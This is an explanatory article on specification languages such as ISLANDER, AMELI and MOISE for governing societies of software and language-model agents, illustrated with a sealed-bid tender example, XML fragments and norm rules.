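# Institutional and organisational specification languages for societies of language-model agents

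## What these languages specify, and the example used throughout

Institutional and organisational specification languages are formal notations for writing down the rules of a group of computer programs separately from the programs themselves. Each program is an agent that decides for itself what to do, and a group of interacting agents is a multi-agent system. An example is an online auction where ten traders' bidding programs compete. A designer uses one of these languages to write a specification, a machine-readable text that lists the roles, the actions open to each role at each stage, and the consequences of breaking a rule. Researchers have built these languages since the 1990s, and the best known are ISLANDER, MOISE, OperA and InstAL. Interest in them revived around 2025, as developers began to build teams of language-model agents. In these agents, a large language model chooses the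 actions, which are usually tool calls or messages. For example, a purchasing assistant might read suppliers' offers and answer them by email.

### Agents that the designer cannot inspect

A company that builds every agent in a system can put the rules into the agents' own code, but this isn't possible when the agents come from different owners. Noriega (2006), in *Fencing the Open Fields*, compared the remedy to a fenced plot, where agents meet on level ground even if the open field outside is confusing and unpredictable. Researchers call a system open when outsiders' agents may join it. According to Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Agent Institutions*, the designer of an open system does not know in advance which agents will take part, when they will come and go, or what their goals are. The designer also has no control over how the agents decide and cannot assume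 that they will comply.

Because the institution has so little to rely on, its rules can only concern what agents visibly do. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) describes the institution's software as a filter. The software cannot control the agents' internals, but only the actions it admits take effect.

A language model rented from another company fits this premise well, since nobody can tell its goals from its code. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) nevertheless objects that the definition used in research on normative multi-agent systems (systems with explicit norms) does not suit language models, because it presupposes agents whose cognitive mechanism somebody designed. The objection holds for the part of that research that builds norm-following agents, and the definition does include mechanisms for deliberating about norms. It is much weaker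 against rules that sit outside the agents, because the people who write such rules start by assuming that the agents' internals are unknown.

Fencing also takes work and is often not worth it, for example in a one-off exchange between two agents. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) lists the circumstances that justify it: the activity repeats, the participants share one state of affairs and can see the rules, something is at stake if they misbehave, and an organisation is there to run the system.

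### The standing example: a sealed-bid tender

A buyer issues a call for tenders with a deadline. Bidders submit sealed bids before the deadline. No bidder may read another's bid. An evaluator must publish the award within two days of the deadline.

The procedure is small, but it has different kinds of rules: a time limit, a ban on seeing certain information, and a duty that somebody can breach by doing nothing. It has a real precedent in Compranet, the Mexican federal government's online procurement system, which Noriega describes. Compranet went into gradual use from 1996 and reached its full range of functions around 2002. A government agency posted its call on the system. Suppliers paid for the detailed request and could ask for clarification, and all participating suppliers saw the questions and answers. The system kept the bids secret until the award and then published only the winning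 one. It enforced the deadlines and stored a copy of every document for appeals and audits. No software agents helped run Compranet, although some suppliers used them to look for interesting calls. Once the system was operating, the government rewrote the procurement regulations as a prose description of what it did.

### Roles, norms and the institution's record

A role is a position that different agents can fill, with its own rights, duties and permitted actions. "Bidder" is a role, and the agents of three rival firms may hold it at once. Designers attach rules to roles because they cannot know in advance which agents will take part.

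A norm is an explicit statement that something is obligatory, permitted or prohibited for a role under a condition, such as the evaluator's duty to publish within two days. Fornara and Balke-Visser (2018), in *Modeling Organizations and Institutions in MAS*, break a norm into its usual parts. The evaluator's norm has a type (obligation), an addressee (the evaluator), an event that activates it (the deadline passes), an event that ends it (publication, or the close of the second day), a content (publish the award) and a sanction. When several agents hold a role, the software creates a separate copy of the norm for each. If three bidders register, each has its own prohibition on reading rival bids, and one bidder's breach does not put the others in breach. Fornara and Balke-Visser recommend writing norms as data in a formal language so that the operator can change a rule while the system runs,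 without reprogramming anything.

Software needs a definition of a bid before it can apply a norm about bids. A counts-as rule provides one by giving an institutional meaning to a plain event, such as a message. In the tender, a message with a price in it counts as a valid bid if the sender is a registered bidder and the deadline has not passed. The philosopher John Searle gave such rules their standard form, "X counts as Y in context C". *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (De Vos, 2025) illustrates it with a person who says "aye" at an auction and thereby offers to buy at the current price. These rules can create actions as well as restrict them. *Organisation Oriented Programming with Moise* (Hübner, Boissier and colleagues, 2017) notes that eBay's bidding protocol is a constraint, but that bidding would not exist as an action without it.

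Counts-as rules introduce a distinction between permission and institutional power, which everyday language blurs. For De Vos, permission is freedom to act without sanction, and institutional power is the capacity to change the institution's affairs by acting. If a bidder's agent announces a winner, no award is created, because the agent lacks that power. An evaluator that publishes too early may have the power but not the permission, in which case the award exists but the evaluator has committed a breach.

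The institutional state is the institution's record of who holds which role, which actions have taken place and what each agent is obliged to do. When the tender closes, it might show three registered bidders, two valid bids and one duty the evaluator has yet to fulfil. D'Inverno and colleagues stress that this record persists even when an agent does not remember what happened. They wrote in 2012 with conventional programs in mind, but the point matters more for a language model, whose short-term memory is whatever text still fits in its input.

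### Blocking a breach or punishing it

Regimentation makes a breach impossible because the software blocks the forbidden action. A tender portal that rejects every late bid regiments the deadline. Enforcement by sanction leaves the breach possible, but detects it and attaches a consequence. For example, an evaluator that publishes on the third day forfeits part of its fee. Noriega and colleagues credit the distinction to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, and add that a rule nobody can break looks more like a law of physics than a norm. *Ubi Lex Ibi Poena*, a paper on the design of enforcement, treats both as ways to make an institution's norms actually affect the agents.

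The choice between them depends partly on which actions the software can control. Regimentation relies on middleware, software between the agents and their environment that checks, forwards or rejects their actions, and middleware can only stop what passes through it. In an example from Noriega and colleagues, a bank can make it impossible to overdraw an account but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the balance. In the tender, the middleware can reject late bids and keep sealed bids in a store that no bidder can open. It cannot block a failure to act, so the evaluator's two-day duty needs a sanction or some other remedy. It also cannot block or detect a conversation in which two bidders fix their prices over a private channel.

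Real systems differ in how tightly they control participants. MASFIT, a system for remote bidding at Catalan fish auctions, attached a controlling program called a governor to each buyer's agent, and all information to and from the agent passed through it. The agent could choose the content of its bids but had no control over the procedure. Noriega reports that breaching the auction's conventions was impossible. Compranet left more room for interpretation, so it relied on publicity, the opposed interests of buyers and suppliers, significant penalties and a central authority that made the final decisions.

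Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, argue that an open system needs sanctions because autonomous agents may not comply with its norms. But a sanction has to matter to the agent. Fornara and colleagues distinguish material penalties, which take effect immediately, from social ones such as a damaged reputation, and think material penalties are probably better where agents cannot use reputation information. They also warn that heavier penalties make contracts riskier and may deter agents from signing them. This reasoning assumes an agent that weighs its losses. A language model may or may not do so, and the older theory doesn't settle the question. Refusing a message, by contrast, blocks it whatever the sender's motives.

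### Two traditions, with a blurred border

Institutional languages, such as ISLANDER and InstAL, specify who may send which message at which point, and what the message brings about. Organisational languages, such as MOISE and OperA, specify how goals and duties are divided. For the tender, an institutional specification would mainly define when a message counts as a bid. An organisational one would split the goal of a signed contract into parts, such as "call issued" and "bids compared", and oblige particular roles to achieve each part.

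Fornara and colleagues distinguish institutions, which concern what can be done, from organisations, which concern who does it. The idea goes back to the economist Douglass North, who separated the rules of a game from the teams that play it. Fornara and Balke-Visser report that researchers often use the two words as synonyms, partly because they adopted the vocabulary each community's reviewers expected. For example, Hübner and colleagues list ISLANDER, an institution language, among the organisation languages.

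The similarities between the two traditions matter more than the boundary between them. Abbas, Shaheen and Amin (2015), in *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems*, contrast both with agent-centred design, in which the designer programs individual agents and hopes that a useful overall pattern emerges, as in an ant colony. Organisation-centred design starts from the structure. The paper repeats Jacques Ferber's principle that the structure should specify the "what", leave the "how" to the agents, and refer to nothing in the agents' minds. Because of this principle, a language model can, at least in theory, fill a role designed for a quite different kind of program.

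### The same tender in prompts alone

A developer who builds the tender with language models today probably wouldn't write a specification. They would instead give each agent a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before any message. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) calls this the agent's profile, which can be anything from a short role description to a full persona. One prompt would tell the buyer's agent to draft a call and send it out. Each bidder's prompt would name the firm, ask for a price by Friday noon and forbid reading other bids. The evaluator's prompt would ask for a comparison and an award by Sunday noon. These rules are prompt-only, meaning that the model receives them as text and no outside mechanism checks compliance or punishes violations.

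Such a team may well complete the tender, and it will handle an oddly worded question better than a rigid protocol would. But Bădică and colleagues point out that telling a language model something updates no database. The model can use the new fact for the rest of the session, but the next user gets no benefit from it. So "bidding has closed" is only a sentence in somebody's conversation. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, observe that natural-language exchanges between agents also lack guaranteed semantics. In their example, a person who wants to avoid a visitor has an assistant ask the host's assistant when the visitor arrives. Instead of looking the time up, the host's assistant might ask the visitor and explain who wanted to know. Older agent languages had separate message types for asking an agent to look something up and asking it to find out from someone else.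 An evaluator would similarly have to guess whether a bidder's remark that it "could probably do it for 40,000" is an offer.

| Fact about the tender | With prompts alone | With an enforced specification |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a bidder | A description in a prompt | An entry in the institutional state |
| Whether bidding is open | Each model's own reading of the date | A clock event that closes bidding for everyone |
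| Whether a message is a bid | The evaluator model's interpretation | The result of a counts-as rule |
| Who has read which bid | Unknown, unless someone logs access | Access refused, or recorded as a breach |
| Whether the award is overdue | Unnoticed, unless an agent happens to check | An open duty with a due time |

A developer can fix much of this with ordinary tools such as a table of bids, a timer and file permissions. Together these are in effect a small institution, but its rules are scattered through code that the other firms in the tender cannot read.

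### From the fish market to language models

The history of these languages begins with *Agent Mediated Auctions*, Noriega's (1997) doctoral thesis at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, which used the fish market as a metaphor for auctions among software agents. The idea grew into the electronic institution, a specification of roles, conversations and norms, run by software that every participant must act through. Together, Hübner and colleagues and De Vos give the dates of the main steps.

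| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Noriega's Fishmarket thesis |
| 1998 | AGR, a model that describes a system by its agents, groups and roles |
| 2000 | MOISE; the extended version MOISE+ follows in 2002 |
| 2001 | ISLANDER, a language for electronic institutions |
| 2004 | AMELI, the software that runs ISLANDER specifications |
| 2006 | InstAL |
| 2009 | ORA4MAS, the software that runs MOISE organisations |
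| 2010 | OperettA, a development tool for OperA |

Working applications remained rare. MASFIT had still not been deployed commercially in 2006, and Noriega and colleagues conceded in 2013 that there were few actual examples. Fornara and Balke-Visser listed a hotel information system, a decision tool for markets in water rights and the fish market, most of them prototypes.

The revival had two sources. In 2025, veterans of the field complained that builders of language-model agents were rediscovering old problems. Dignum and Dignum tabulated classical concepts and marked norms, institutions and roles as not modelled in current agentic AI, while admitting that their own community had failed to communicate its results. The entry is too sweeping for roles, which many language-model teams assign, though only as text in a prompt. In January 2026, *Institutional AI* (2026) presented a governance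 framework for language-model agents that builds explicitly on ISLANDER, AMELI, AGR, MOISE+ and OperA. A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), applied the framework to simulated firms that might collude. It supplements regimentation and sanctions with meta-governance, the revision of norms after the system has visibly failed, and writes its rules in its own notation, the governance graph.

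## ISLANDER and AMELI: institutions made of scenes and permitted messages

ISLANDER's design goes back to the fish auctions of Mediterranean harbours, the model for Noriega's thesis. D'Inverno and colleagues describe how one works. An auctioneer calls falling prices for a box of fish, and a buyer who accepts a price gets the box. If several buyers accept at once, the auctioneer starts again at a higher price. If nobody has accepted when the price reaches the seller's reserve, the auctioneer withdraws the box. Elsewhere in the market, staff weigh the incoming fish, register buyers and settle accounts. These activities run at the same time but depend on one another. For example, a buyer who bids beyond their credit cannot return until the accounts office restores it.

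Nearly everything important in this market happens because somebody says something. For example, money leaves a buyer's account when the auctioneer declares the box sold. ISLANDER therefore lets agents act on an institution only by sending a message or moving from one activity to another.

ISLANDER is both a specification language and the graphical editor in which a designer draws the specification. The editor exports an XML file, and a separate program, AMELI, reads the file and runs the institution. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) stress in *AMELI* that the same program can run any ISLANDER specification, so a designer who changes the rules only has to load a new file. D'Inverno and colleagues later wrote the operational semantics in the formal notation Z, defining exactly how each action changes the institution's state.

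### The dialogical framework: roles and vocabulary

*An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) divides a specification into four parts. The first, the dialogical framework, lists the roles, the message types and the terms that messages may contain. A message's type is the act the sender performs by sending it, such as informing, requesting or committing to something.

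The running example is a double auction, in which sellers submit offers, buyers submit demands and a trade manager matches them. An outside agent enters as a trader, a role that includes both buyer and seller. The trade manager role is internal, meaning that only the institution's own staff agents can play it, and it is incompatible with the trader role.

The tender needs five terms (call, bid, closed, award, and bids, which is the full list sent to the evaluator), two message types (inform and commit) and three roles (buyer, bidder and evaluator). An internal role, a clerk who receives the sealed bids, also helps. The designer would declare bidder and evaluator incompatible so that no agent can judge its own bid. Because this rule applies to individual agents, a firm could get round it by entering two under different names.

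### Scenes: who may say what, and when

A scene is one bounded interaction with its own roles and rules of conduct. In ISLANDER it is a directed graph. Each node is a state of the conversation, and each arc carries either a message template or a timeout. One arc in the double auction has this label:

`inform(?b:buyer, ?t:tradeMgr, demand(?demand))`

A question mark indicates a value that the actual message supplies, so any agent in the buyer role may send the trade manager any demand. An exclamation mark, in the notation of d'Inverno and colleagues, refers to a value that an earlier message has already fixed. In their fish auction, a bid must contain `!current_price`, so a buyer can accept only the price the auctioneer has just called.

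An arc can also have conditions, which must hold before the message takes effect, and updates, which change the institution's records afterwards. In the fish auction, a buyer needs enough credit to cover the price, and a sale reduces that credit. The scene also sets how many agents may hold each role and the states in which they may enter or leave. The fish auction allows one auctioneer and up to 100 buyers, and all of them must stay until it ends.

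The tender fits into two main scenes:

| Scene | From and to | Message or timeout | Sender and receiver | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tendering | start → open | inform: call(item, deadline) | buyer to all | The deadline lies ahead |
| Tendering | open → open | commit: bid(item, price) | bidder to clerk | Before the deadline; price above zero; first bid from this bidder |
| Tendering | open → closed | inform: closed(item) | clerk to all | The deadline has passed |
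| Evaluation | start → comparing | inform: bids(item, list) | clerk to evaluator | None |
| Evaluation | comparing → awarded | inform: award(item, winner) | evaluator to all | The winner made a valid bid |
| Evaluation | comparing → overdue | timeout | none | Two days without a message |
| Evaluation | overdue → awarded | inform: award(item, winner) | evaluator to all | The winner made a valid bid |

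The second arc leads back to its starting state, so any number of bidders can use it. The bids stay sealed because each goes only to the clerk, and no arc lets a bidder ask for another bidder's.

In this model, a timeout restarts after every successful message. If the open state had a one-week timeout, a bid every few days could keep the tender open indefinitely. The bidding deadline is therefore written as a condition on each bid, and the clerk announces the close. A timeout does suit the evaluator's two-day limit, because the only message that could restart it is the award itself.

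### The performative structure: moving between scenes

The third part of the specification, the performative structure, is a map of the scenes and the routes between them. An agent that leaves a scene first goes to a transition, a kind of waiting room. At an "or" transition, the agent chooses where to go next. At an "and" transition, agents wait for one another and then move on together. The arcs leading out of a transition determine whether an agent joins one running copy of a scene, several, or all of them, or starts a new one.

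Each arc names the roles that may use it and can have its own conditions. In the fish market of d'Inverno and colleagues, a buyer who has bought nothing can go straight from the auction to the exit, but one who has bought fish must go through the accounts office. To close the market, the auctioneer, the accountant and the two administrators who register buyers and sellers must all reach the same "and" transition before any of them can leave. Agents can also change roles as they move. In the double auction, a trader becomes a buyer or a seller when it moves from the meeting room to the trading room.

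For the tender, the map would run from the entry to a registration scene, then to Tendering, Evaluation and the exit. A buyer's agent would follow an arc that starts a new copy of Tendering, and bidders would follow arcs that let them join one or more open tenders. A firm could then bid in three tenders at once, and AMELI would track its role and position in each.

### Norms that reach from one scene into another

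A scene's graph governs what agents can say within that scene. The fourth part, the norms, makes something said in one scene create a duty in another. Esteva and colleagues write a norm as a rule. If agents have sent certain messages in certain scenes, and certain conditions on their contents hold, and certain other messages have not yet followed, then somebody has an obligation to send a particular message in a particular scene. The evaluator's duty would read:

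`done(Tendering, inform(clerk, all, closed(item)))`
`and not done(Evaluation, inform(evaluator, all, award(item, winner)))`
`→ obliged(evaluator, Evaluation, inform(evaluator, all, award(item, winner)))`

When the system runs, AMELI splits this norm into two rules. When the closing message is sent, the first rule adds the obligation to the evaluator's record and creates the second rule, which deletes the obligation after the award on that particular item. AMELI applies these rules only to messages that the agent has sent or received, so the evaluator must attend Tendering to receive the clerk's closing message. Otherwise, its obligation would never begin.

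Norms in this form have neither a deadline nor a penalty. AMELI can report that the evaluator still owes an award, and the timeout can move the scene to "overdue", but neither penalises the evaluator. This gap matters because the duty to make an award is the one rule in the tender that no software can enforce by refusing a message.

### How AMELI runs the specification

AMELI is itself a multi-agent system, made of four kinds of staff program. One institution manager starts the institution, admits agents and opens new scenes. Each running scene has a scene manager, and each transition has a transition manager. Every outside agent has a governor like those in MASFIT, much as the later framework Lamas pairs a position with the member that fills it. An outside agent can contact only its governor through AMELI. It needs only to be able to open a channel to that governor, so its developers can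 use any language or architecture.

Esteva and colleagues also define the messages between an agent and its governor. Each has fields for the conversation identifier, the requested action and the action's parameters. The governor first answers "agree" if the request is correct, "refuse" if it is incorrect, or "unknown" if it is unintelligible. Once AMELI has processed a correct request, the governor reports success, or failure with a reason.

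D'Inverno and colleagues work through an admissible message, a bid of 10 euros for a box of cod. The bidder is John Doe and the auctioneer John Smith. Combined with AMELI's division of labour, the steps are these:

1. John Doe's governor forwards the bid to the scene manager, which collects the templates on all arcs leaving the scene's current state.
2. The scene manager fills in what the conversation has already fixed: the item is cod, the price is 10 euros and the auctioneer is John Smith. The bid template now allows any bidder to commit to John Smith to pay 10 euros for the cod.
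3. It compares the message with the templates. The bid fits one of them, with John Doe in the open slot for the bidder. If no template fitted, or more than one, the result would be an error.
4. It adds the new values to the conversation's history and tests the arc's condition, that John Doe has at least 10 euros of credit.
5. The condition holds, so the scene moves to its next state and John Doe's credit falls by 10 euros. John Smith's governor delivers the bid, and John Doe's governor reports success.

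The inadmissible message comes from a double auction run that Esteva and colleagues recorded. A buyer's agent called BIGWire tried to submit a demand for 0 units at 18 euros. The message broke a condition in the specification, so the scene manager rejected it and BIGWire's governor reported the failure. After a rejection, the scene stays in the same state, the history returns to what it was before the attempt, and the sellers never receive the message. AMELI's monitoring tool logs rejected messages alongside accepted ones, so an operator can see that an agent keeps trying.

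Under this thorough regimentation, a late bid in the tender would fail in the same way. A bidder's attempt to announce an award would also fail, because no arc gives that message to the bidder role.

### What ISLANDER can check before anything runs

Because the specification is a set of graphs, the editor can check it for mistakes before any agent joins. Arcos and colleagues list four groups of checks. The first confirms that every element the specification refers to exists. The second confirms that agents cannot get stuck between scenes and can always reach the exit. The third confirms that every state within a scene can be reached from the start and has a path to an end. The fourth confirms that an agent can get to the scene where it must fulfil an obligation. If the tender's designer forgot to let the evaluator move from Tendering to Evaluation, the fourth check would find a duty that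 nobody could perform.

A specification can pass these checks and still be wrong. D'Inverno and colleagues admit that ISLANDER tests only some of the properties in their formal model, and that its programmers must add each test separately. They show how a person can check the rest by hand. In one version of the fish auction, the designer gave the auctioneer a state for entering but none for leaving, and checking the formal definition line by line reveals the error.

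The checks also cover only structure, so they can pass a graph whose arc conditions are wrong. The fish auction that d'Inverno and colleagues print has such a fault. Every new price the auctioneer calls must be above the reserve, but the arc for announcing a sale requires a price at or below it. If the conditions are read literally, a good bid takes the scene to a state it can never leave. The sale condition probably belongs to the withdrawal of unsold fish. The tender in the table has a similar flaw. An award must name a winner with a valid bid, so if nobody bids, Evaluation never ends. Requiring a minimum number of bidders wouldn't help, because a bidder can join without bidding. The designer has to add an arc for "no award".

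Simulation can catch faults like these. The same toolset includes SIMDEI, which lets a designer run the institution with test agents and observe the results. Arcos and colleagues advise making the test agents as similar as possible to the expected participants, which is difficult when outsiders will write those participants.

### Whatever has no arc is forbidden

Suppose a bidder in the tender wants to ask whether the price should include delivery. Compranet allowed such questions, but the table above has no arc for them, so the scene manager would reject the question the same way it rejects a late bid. The designer just didn't think of questions, but neither a reader of the specification nor an agent that receives the refusal can tell this omission from a deliberate prohibition.

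García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, call electronic institutions strict because only the interactions in the design can take place. To address this, they propose a rule language that separates attempted messages from accepted ones. Agents may attempt any message, and rules determine what happens to it by comparing it with explicit permissions, prohibitions and obligations, which the institutional state stores as facts.

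The designer can now choose a response to each breach. One example rule discards a prohibited message and fines the sender 10% of its credit. Another accepts a certain kind of message even if it is prohibited, so that a separate rule can punish it. Under a third, an agent that misses the deadline for an obligation pays the institution 20 euros, and the system records the penalty so as not to charge it twice. The evaluator's duty lacked such a rule. The language can also settle conflicts, for example when an agent has both an obligation and a prohibition to send the same message. The designer states which prevails or has the system raise an exception.

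D'Inverno and colleagues report three arguments for letting agents break rules: legal systems work that way, a breach sometimes serves the common goal better than compliance, and autonomy means little if an agent cannot disobey. García-Camino and colleagues add that a forbidden action may bring benefits that the designers did not foresee and that outweigh the penalty. These arguments are weak for the deadline for bids, because refusing a late message is simple and leaves nothing to repair. They are stronger for duties such as the award, and for rules whose author is unsure that they cover every case.

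The reply is only partial, though. In García-Camino and colleagues' version of a scene, an attempt moves the conversation forward only if the graph has an arc for it. Explicit norms mostly narrow what the graph allows. They make deliberate bans visible and violations punishable, but the question about delivery still can't move the conversation forward until somebody adds an arc or a rule for it. The designer can also make more mistakes in the richer language, because the order of conditions within a rule matters and the rules have to work together.

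Another remedy would be to let the protocol change. D'Inverno and colleagues concede that their framework is not designed for adding scenes or altering a protocol during a run. They point to commitment-based protocols, in which agents reason about what a promise or an offer binds them to and need not follow a fixed sequence of states. They expect such protocols to be more concise and easier to change, but leave open what the institution would lose by using them.

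### What a governor would require of a language model

A language model could sit behind a governor just as a conventional program does, but it would need a small adapter to turn its output into the three fields a governor accepts. To bid in the tender, the model would have to supply the identifier of the right Tendering scene, the action of speaking in that scene, and a message of type "commit" to the clerk with an item and a price. Its role would come from the institution's own records, so a bidder that wrote "as the evaluator, I hereby award the contract" would still be a bidder.

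The governor would block the remark that a firm "could probably do it for 40,000", because the remark has no message type and doesn't fit the vocabulary. The model would have to commit to 40,000 or send nothing. It loses some of the flexibility that makes language models useful in negotiation, but the clerk no longer has to guess what is an offer. A refused model can try again, and when a correctly formed request fails, the governor gives the reason. The model can also query the governor about its own obligations, the state of the scene and who is present.

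All this would hold for any agent behind the governor. Researchers later tested this property by replacing the agents in a simulated settlement with language models. But the governor checks only form, role, timing and the conditions the designer wrote down. If the model drops a zero and commits its firm to 4,000, the bid is still valid. An evaluator's message is also valid if it picks the worst offer on the list.

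## MOISE and JaCaMo: organisations made of roles, missions and obligations

An ISLANDER specification scripts the tender message by message. A MOISE specification lists the goals the participants have to achieve, such as a published award, and divides them among the roles. The agents decide how to talk to each other. A bidder can ask whether the price should include delivery, because the specification doesn't restrict which messages agents may send. However, the software records less than it would with ISLANDER, since it can note that a firm has submitted a bid but not the amount.

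MOISE is short for "Model of Organisation for multI-agent SystEms". A MOISE specification has a structural, a functional and a normative part. The software now comes with JaCaMo, a platform that also supplies the agents and their environment. The Moise project's website directs users to JaCaMo for the latest version.

### The structural part: roles, groups and links

*Moise tutorial* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2010) explains the structural part with a football team. Roles inherit from one another. A goalkeeper is a kind of back, so it may do whatever a back may do. Agents play roles inside groups, here an attack and a defence within the team, and each group sets a minimum and maximum number of players per role. A group that meets these limits is "well-formed". Limits can also apply across subgroups. The leader may play in attack or defence, but the team as a whole must have exactly one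 leader.

Roles can also have three kinds of links, each of which includes the one before it. Acquaintance means that one role knows of another, communication means that it may send the other messages, and authority means that it may direct the other. But these links are mostly descriptive. *Moise specifications* (Hübner, 2013) defines how the software turns a specification into enforceable rules, and its example program contains no rule about links. Leaving out the link between two bidders therefore doesn't stop them from messaging each other.

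The tender needs one group with a buyer, an evaluator and at least two bidders. MOISE treats two roles as incompatible unless the designer declares them compatible, so a bidder cannot also be the evaluator in the same group, a rule the designer had to write in ISLANDER.

### The functional part: a goal tree divided into missions

The functional part consists of schemes. A scheme is a tree that breaks one overall goal into smaller ones, which the agents must achieve in sequence, in parallel or by choosing one of them. The designer groups the goals into missions. An agent that commits to a mission commits to all of its goals, and each mission has a minimum and maximum number of agents. In the tender, the buyer's mission contains two goals, issuing the call and closing the bidding.

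Most goals in MOISE are achievement goals, which an agent completes and reports. Each can have a time limit and a set number of agents who must achieve it. Agents pursue maintenance goals for as long as the scheme runs and never report them as finished.

### The normative part: which role must take which mission

The normative part connects roles to missions. Each norm requires or permits agents in a given role to commit to a given mission, optionally under a condition and within a time limit. The fragment below encodes the tender in all three parts. This illustration follows the style of MOISE's XML files but omits the headers and wrapping tags that a working file needs.

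```xml
<!-- Structural: who takes part -->
<group-specification id="tenderGroup">
  <role id="buyer"     min="1" max="1"/>
  <role id="bidder"    min="2" max="20"/>
  <role id="evaluator" min="1" max="1"/>
</group-specification>

<!-- Functional: what they achieve -->
<scheme id="tender">
  <goal id="contractAwarded">
    <plan operator="sequence">
      <goal id="issueCall" ttf="1 day"/>
      <goal id="collectBids">
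        <plan operator="parallel">
          <goal id="submitBid" min="1" ttf="7 days"/>
          <goal id="closeBidding" ttf="7 days"/>
        </plan>
      </goal>
      <goal id="publishAward" ttf="2 days"/>
    </plan>
  </goal>
  <mission id="mBuy" min="1" max="1">
    <goal id="issueCall"/> <goal id="closeBidding"/>
  </mission>
  <mission id="mBid" min="0" max="20"> <goal id="submitBid"/> </mission>
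  <mission id="mEvaluate" min="1" max="1"> <goal id="publishAward"/> </mission>
</scheme>

<!-- Normative: who must or may commit to what -->
<norm id="n1" type="obligation" role="buyer"     mission="mBuy"      time-constraint="1 day"/>
<norm id="n2" type="permission" role="bidder"    mission="mBid"/>
<norm id="n3" type="obligation" role="evaluator" mission="mEvaluate" time-constraint="1 day"/>
```

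A scheme starts only when every mission has its minimum number of agents. The minimum for `mBid` is zero because, if it were two, the buyer could not issue the call until two firms had committed to bidding on it. Without the `min="1"` on `submitBid`, MOISE would wait for every committed bidder to submit a bid, and one firm that changed its mind could hold up the tender for everyone.

The time limit `ttf` ("time to fulfil") starts when a goal becomes enabled, meaning that the goals before it are complete. This is why the tree has no separate goal for comparing the bids. If it had one, the evaluator's two days would start only after the comparison, however long that took.

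Some of the tender's rules don't fit in the specification. A time limit sets only the latest time for closing the bidding, so the buyer could close it after an hour. Closing the bidding doesn't invalidate a late bid, because MOISE handles goals, not messages. A norm in the normative part can only be an obligation or a permission to take on a mission, so it can't express the ban on reading rival bids. These rules have to go into the environment, as the section on JaCaMo explains. A tender with no bids also stalls, as it did in the ISLANDER version.

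### Boards that keep the organisation's records

In early MOISE systems, a central manager program held the organisation's state, and agents sent it requests. Boissier and Hübner (2009), in *A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations*, objected that this separate layer controlled the agents and gave them no part in running their own organisation. Their replacement, ORA4MAS, keeps the state in organisational artifacts. An artifact is a passive object in the agents' shared environment, with operations that agents can call and properties they can observe.

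The main artifacts are boards. A GroupBoard manages one group and lets agents adopt or leave roles. A SchemeBoard manages one running scheme and lets agents commit to missions and report goals. If the buyer runs three tenders at once, each has its own SchemeBoard. In the 2009 design, a NormativeBoard shows which duties are open, fulfilled or breached.

The same design includes a ReputationBoard, which scores each agent. One score, obedience, is the number of obligatory goals the agent has achieved divided by the number it was supposed to achieve. An evaluator that published three of four awards would score 0.75. Boissier and Hübner call this an indirect sanction, since other agents may hesitate to work with a low scorer. They add that the score isn't the agent's reputation, which is what other agents say about it.

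### Translation into a simpler norm language

MOISE automatically translates each XML specification into a smaller language called NOPL, rather than having the boards interpret the XML directly. *A Normative Organisation Programming Language for Organisation Management Infrastructures* (2009) explains that direct interpretation of such high-level languages led to heavyweight programs that were hard to change. A NOPL program contains facts (this agent plays that role), rules for deriving further facts (this goal is now enabled) and norms. When its condition holds, a norm either creates an obligation or declares a failure, in which case the software must undo the change that caused the failure.

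One general norm does most of the work. Simplified and filled in for the evaluator, it reads:

`committed(Agent, mEvaluate) and well_formed(tender)`
`and enabled(publishAward) and not satisfied(publishAward)`
`→ obligation(Agent, achieved(publishAward), now + 2 days)`

MOISE imposes duties in two stages. The role obliges an agent to commit to a mission, and the commitment obliges it to achieve the mission's goals as they become enabled. A bidder is only permitted to commit, so it can ignore the tender. If it commits, it takes on a duty to bid, which lasts until the first bid from any firm satisfies the goal.

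### The life of one obligation

The evaluator's duty to publish an award passes through these steps:

1. An agent asks the GroupBoard for the evaluator role. The board checks that the role exists in this group, has a free place and is compatible with any role the agent already holds there.
2. The buyer creates a SchemeBoard for the tender and makes the group responsible for it. Norm `n3` now applies, and the agent has one day to commit to `mEvaluate`.
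3. The agent commits, which fulfils that first obligation. Once the buyer has committed too, the scheme is well-formed and the buyer must issue the call.
4. A bidder reports a bid and the buyer closes the bidding. This enables `publishAward`. The software creates the evaluator's second obligation, in the state "active", with a deadline two days away.
5. If the evaluator reports the award in time, the obligation becomes "fulfilled" and the scheme is complete. If the two days run out first, it becomes "unfulfilled", and the software signals the breach to the agents committed to the scheme.

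An obligation can also become "inactive" when the situation that gave rise to it no longer holds. The Moise project's guide to the underlying norm language gives the example of a duty that applies to Alice only while she plays the role of boss. If she gives up that role, the duty lapses, and this does not count as a breach.

After a breach, the award is still outstanding, and the tender cannot continue until it is published. Boissier, Bordini and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensions in programming multi-agent systems*, suggest a remedy for a similar case, in which a contractor fails to deliver. Another agent blacklists the contractor and marks the missing goal as satisfied so that work can continue. In the tender, this would falsely record that the award had been published. A second scheme for appointing a replacement evaluator would be safer.

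The designer can also oblige one agent to punish another. In the tutorial by Hübner and colleagues, agents write a paper together, and if one of them misses a deadline, the editor has three hours to commit to a mission whose goal is to sanction the late agent. The buyer could have the same duty towards a late evaluator. But the software only tracks whether an agent reports that it applied the sanction. The norm language also has sanction rules, which can produce a fact such as "Bob owes a fine of 100", but an agent or another program must still collect the money.

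### What the software refuses and what it leaves to the agents

Boissier and colleagues' claim that their approach does not regiment agents' behaviour is true of the work agents do, but MOISE does regiment administrative steps, such as adopting a role. Under Hübner's 2013 definition, it does so by default. The table applies those defaults to the tender.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A bidder asks to be evaluator as well | Refusal |
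| A bidder commits to the evaluator's mission | Refusal |
| The evaluator reports an award before bidding closes | Refusal |
| The buyer drops its mission halfway | Refusal |
| The evaluator never commits to its mission | An unfulfilled obligation on record |
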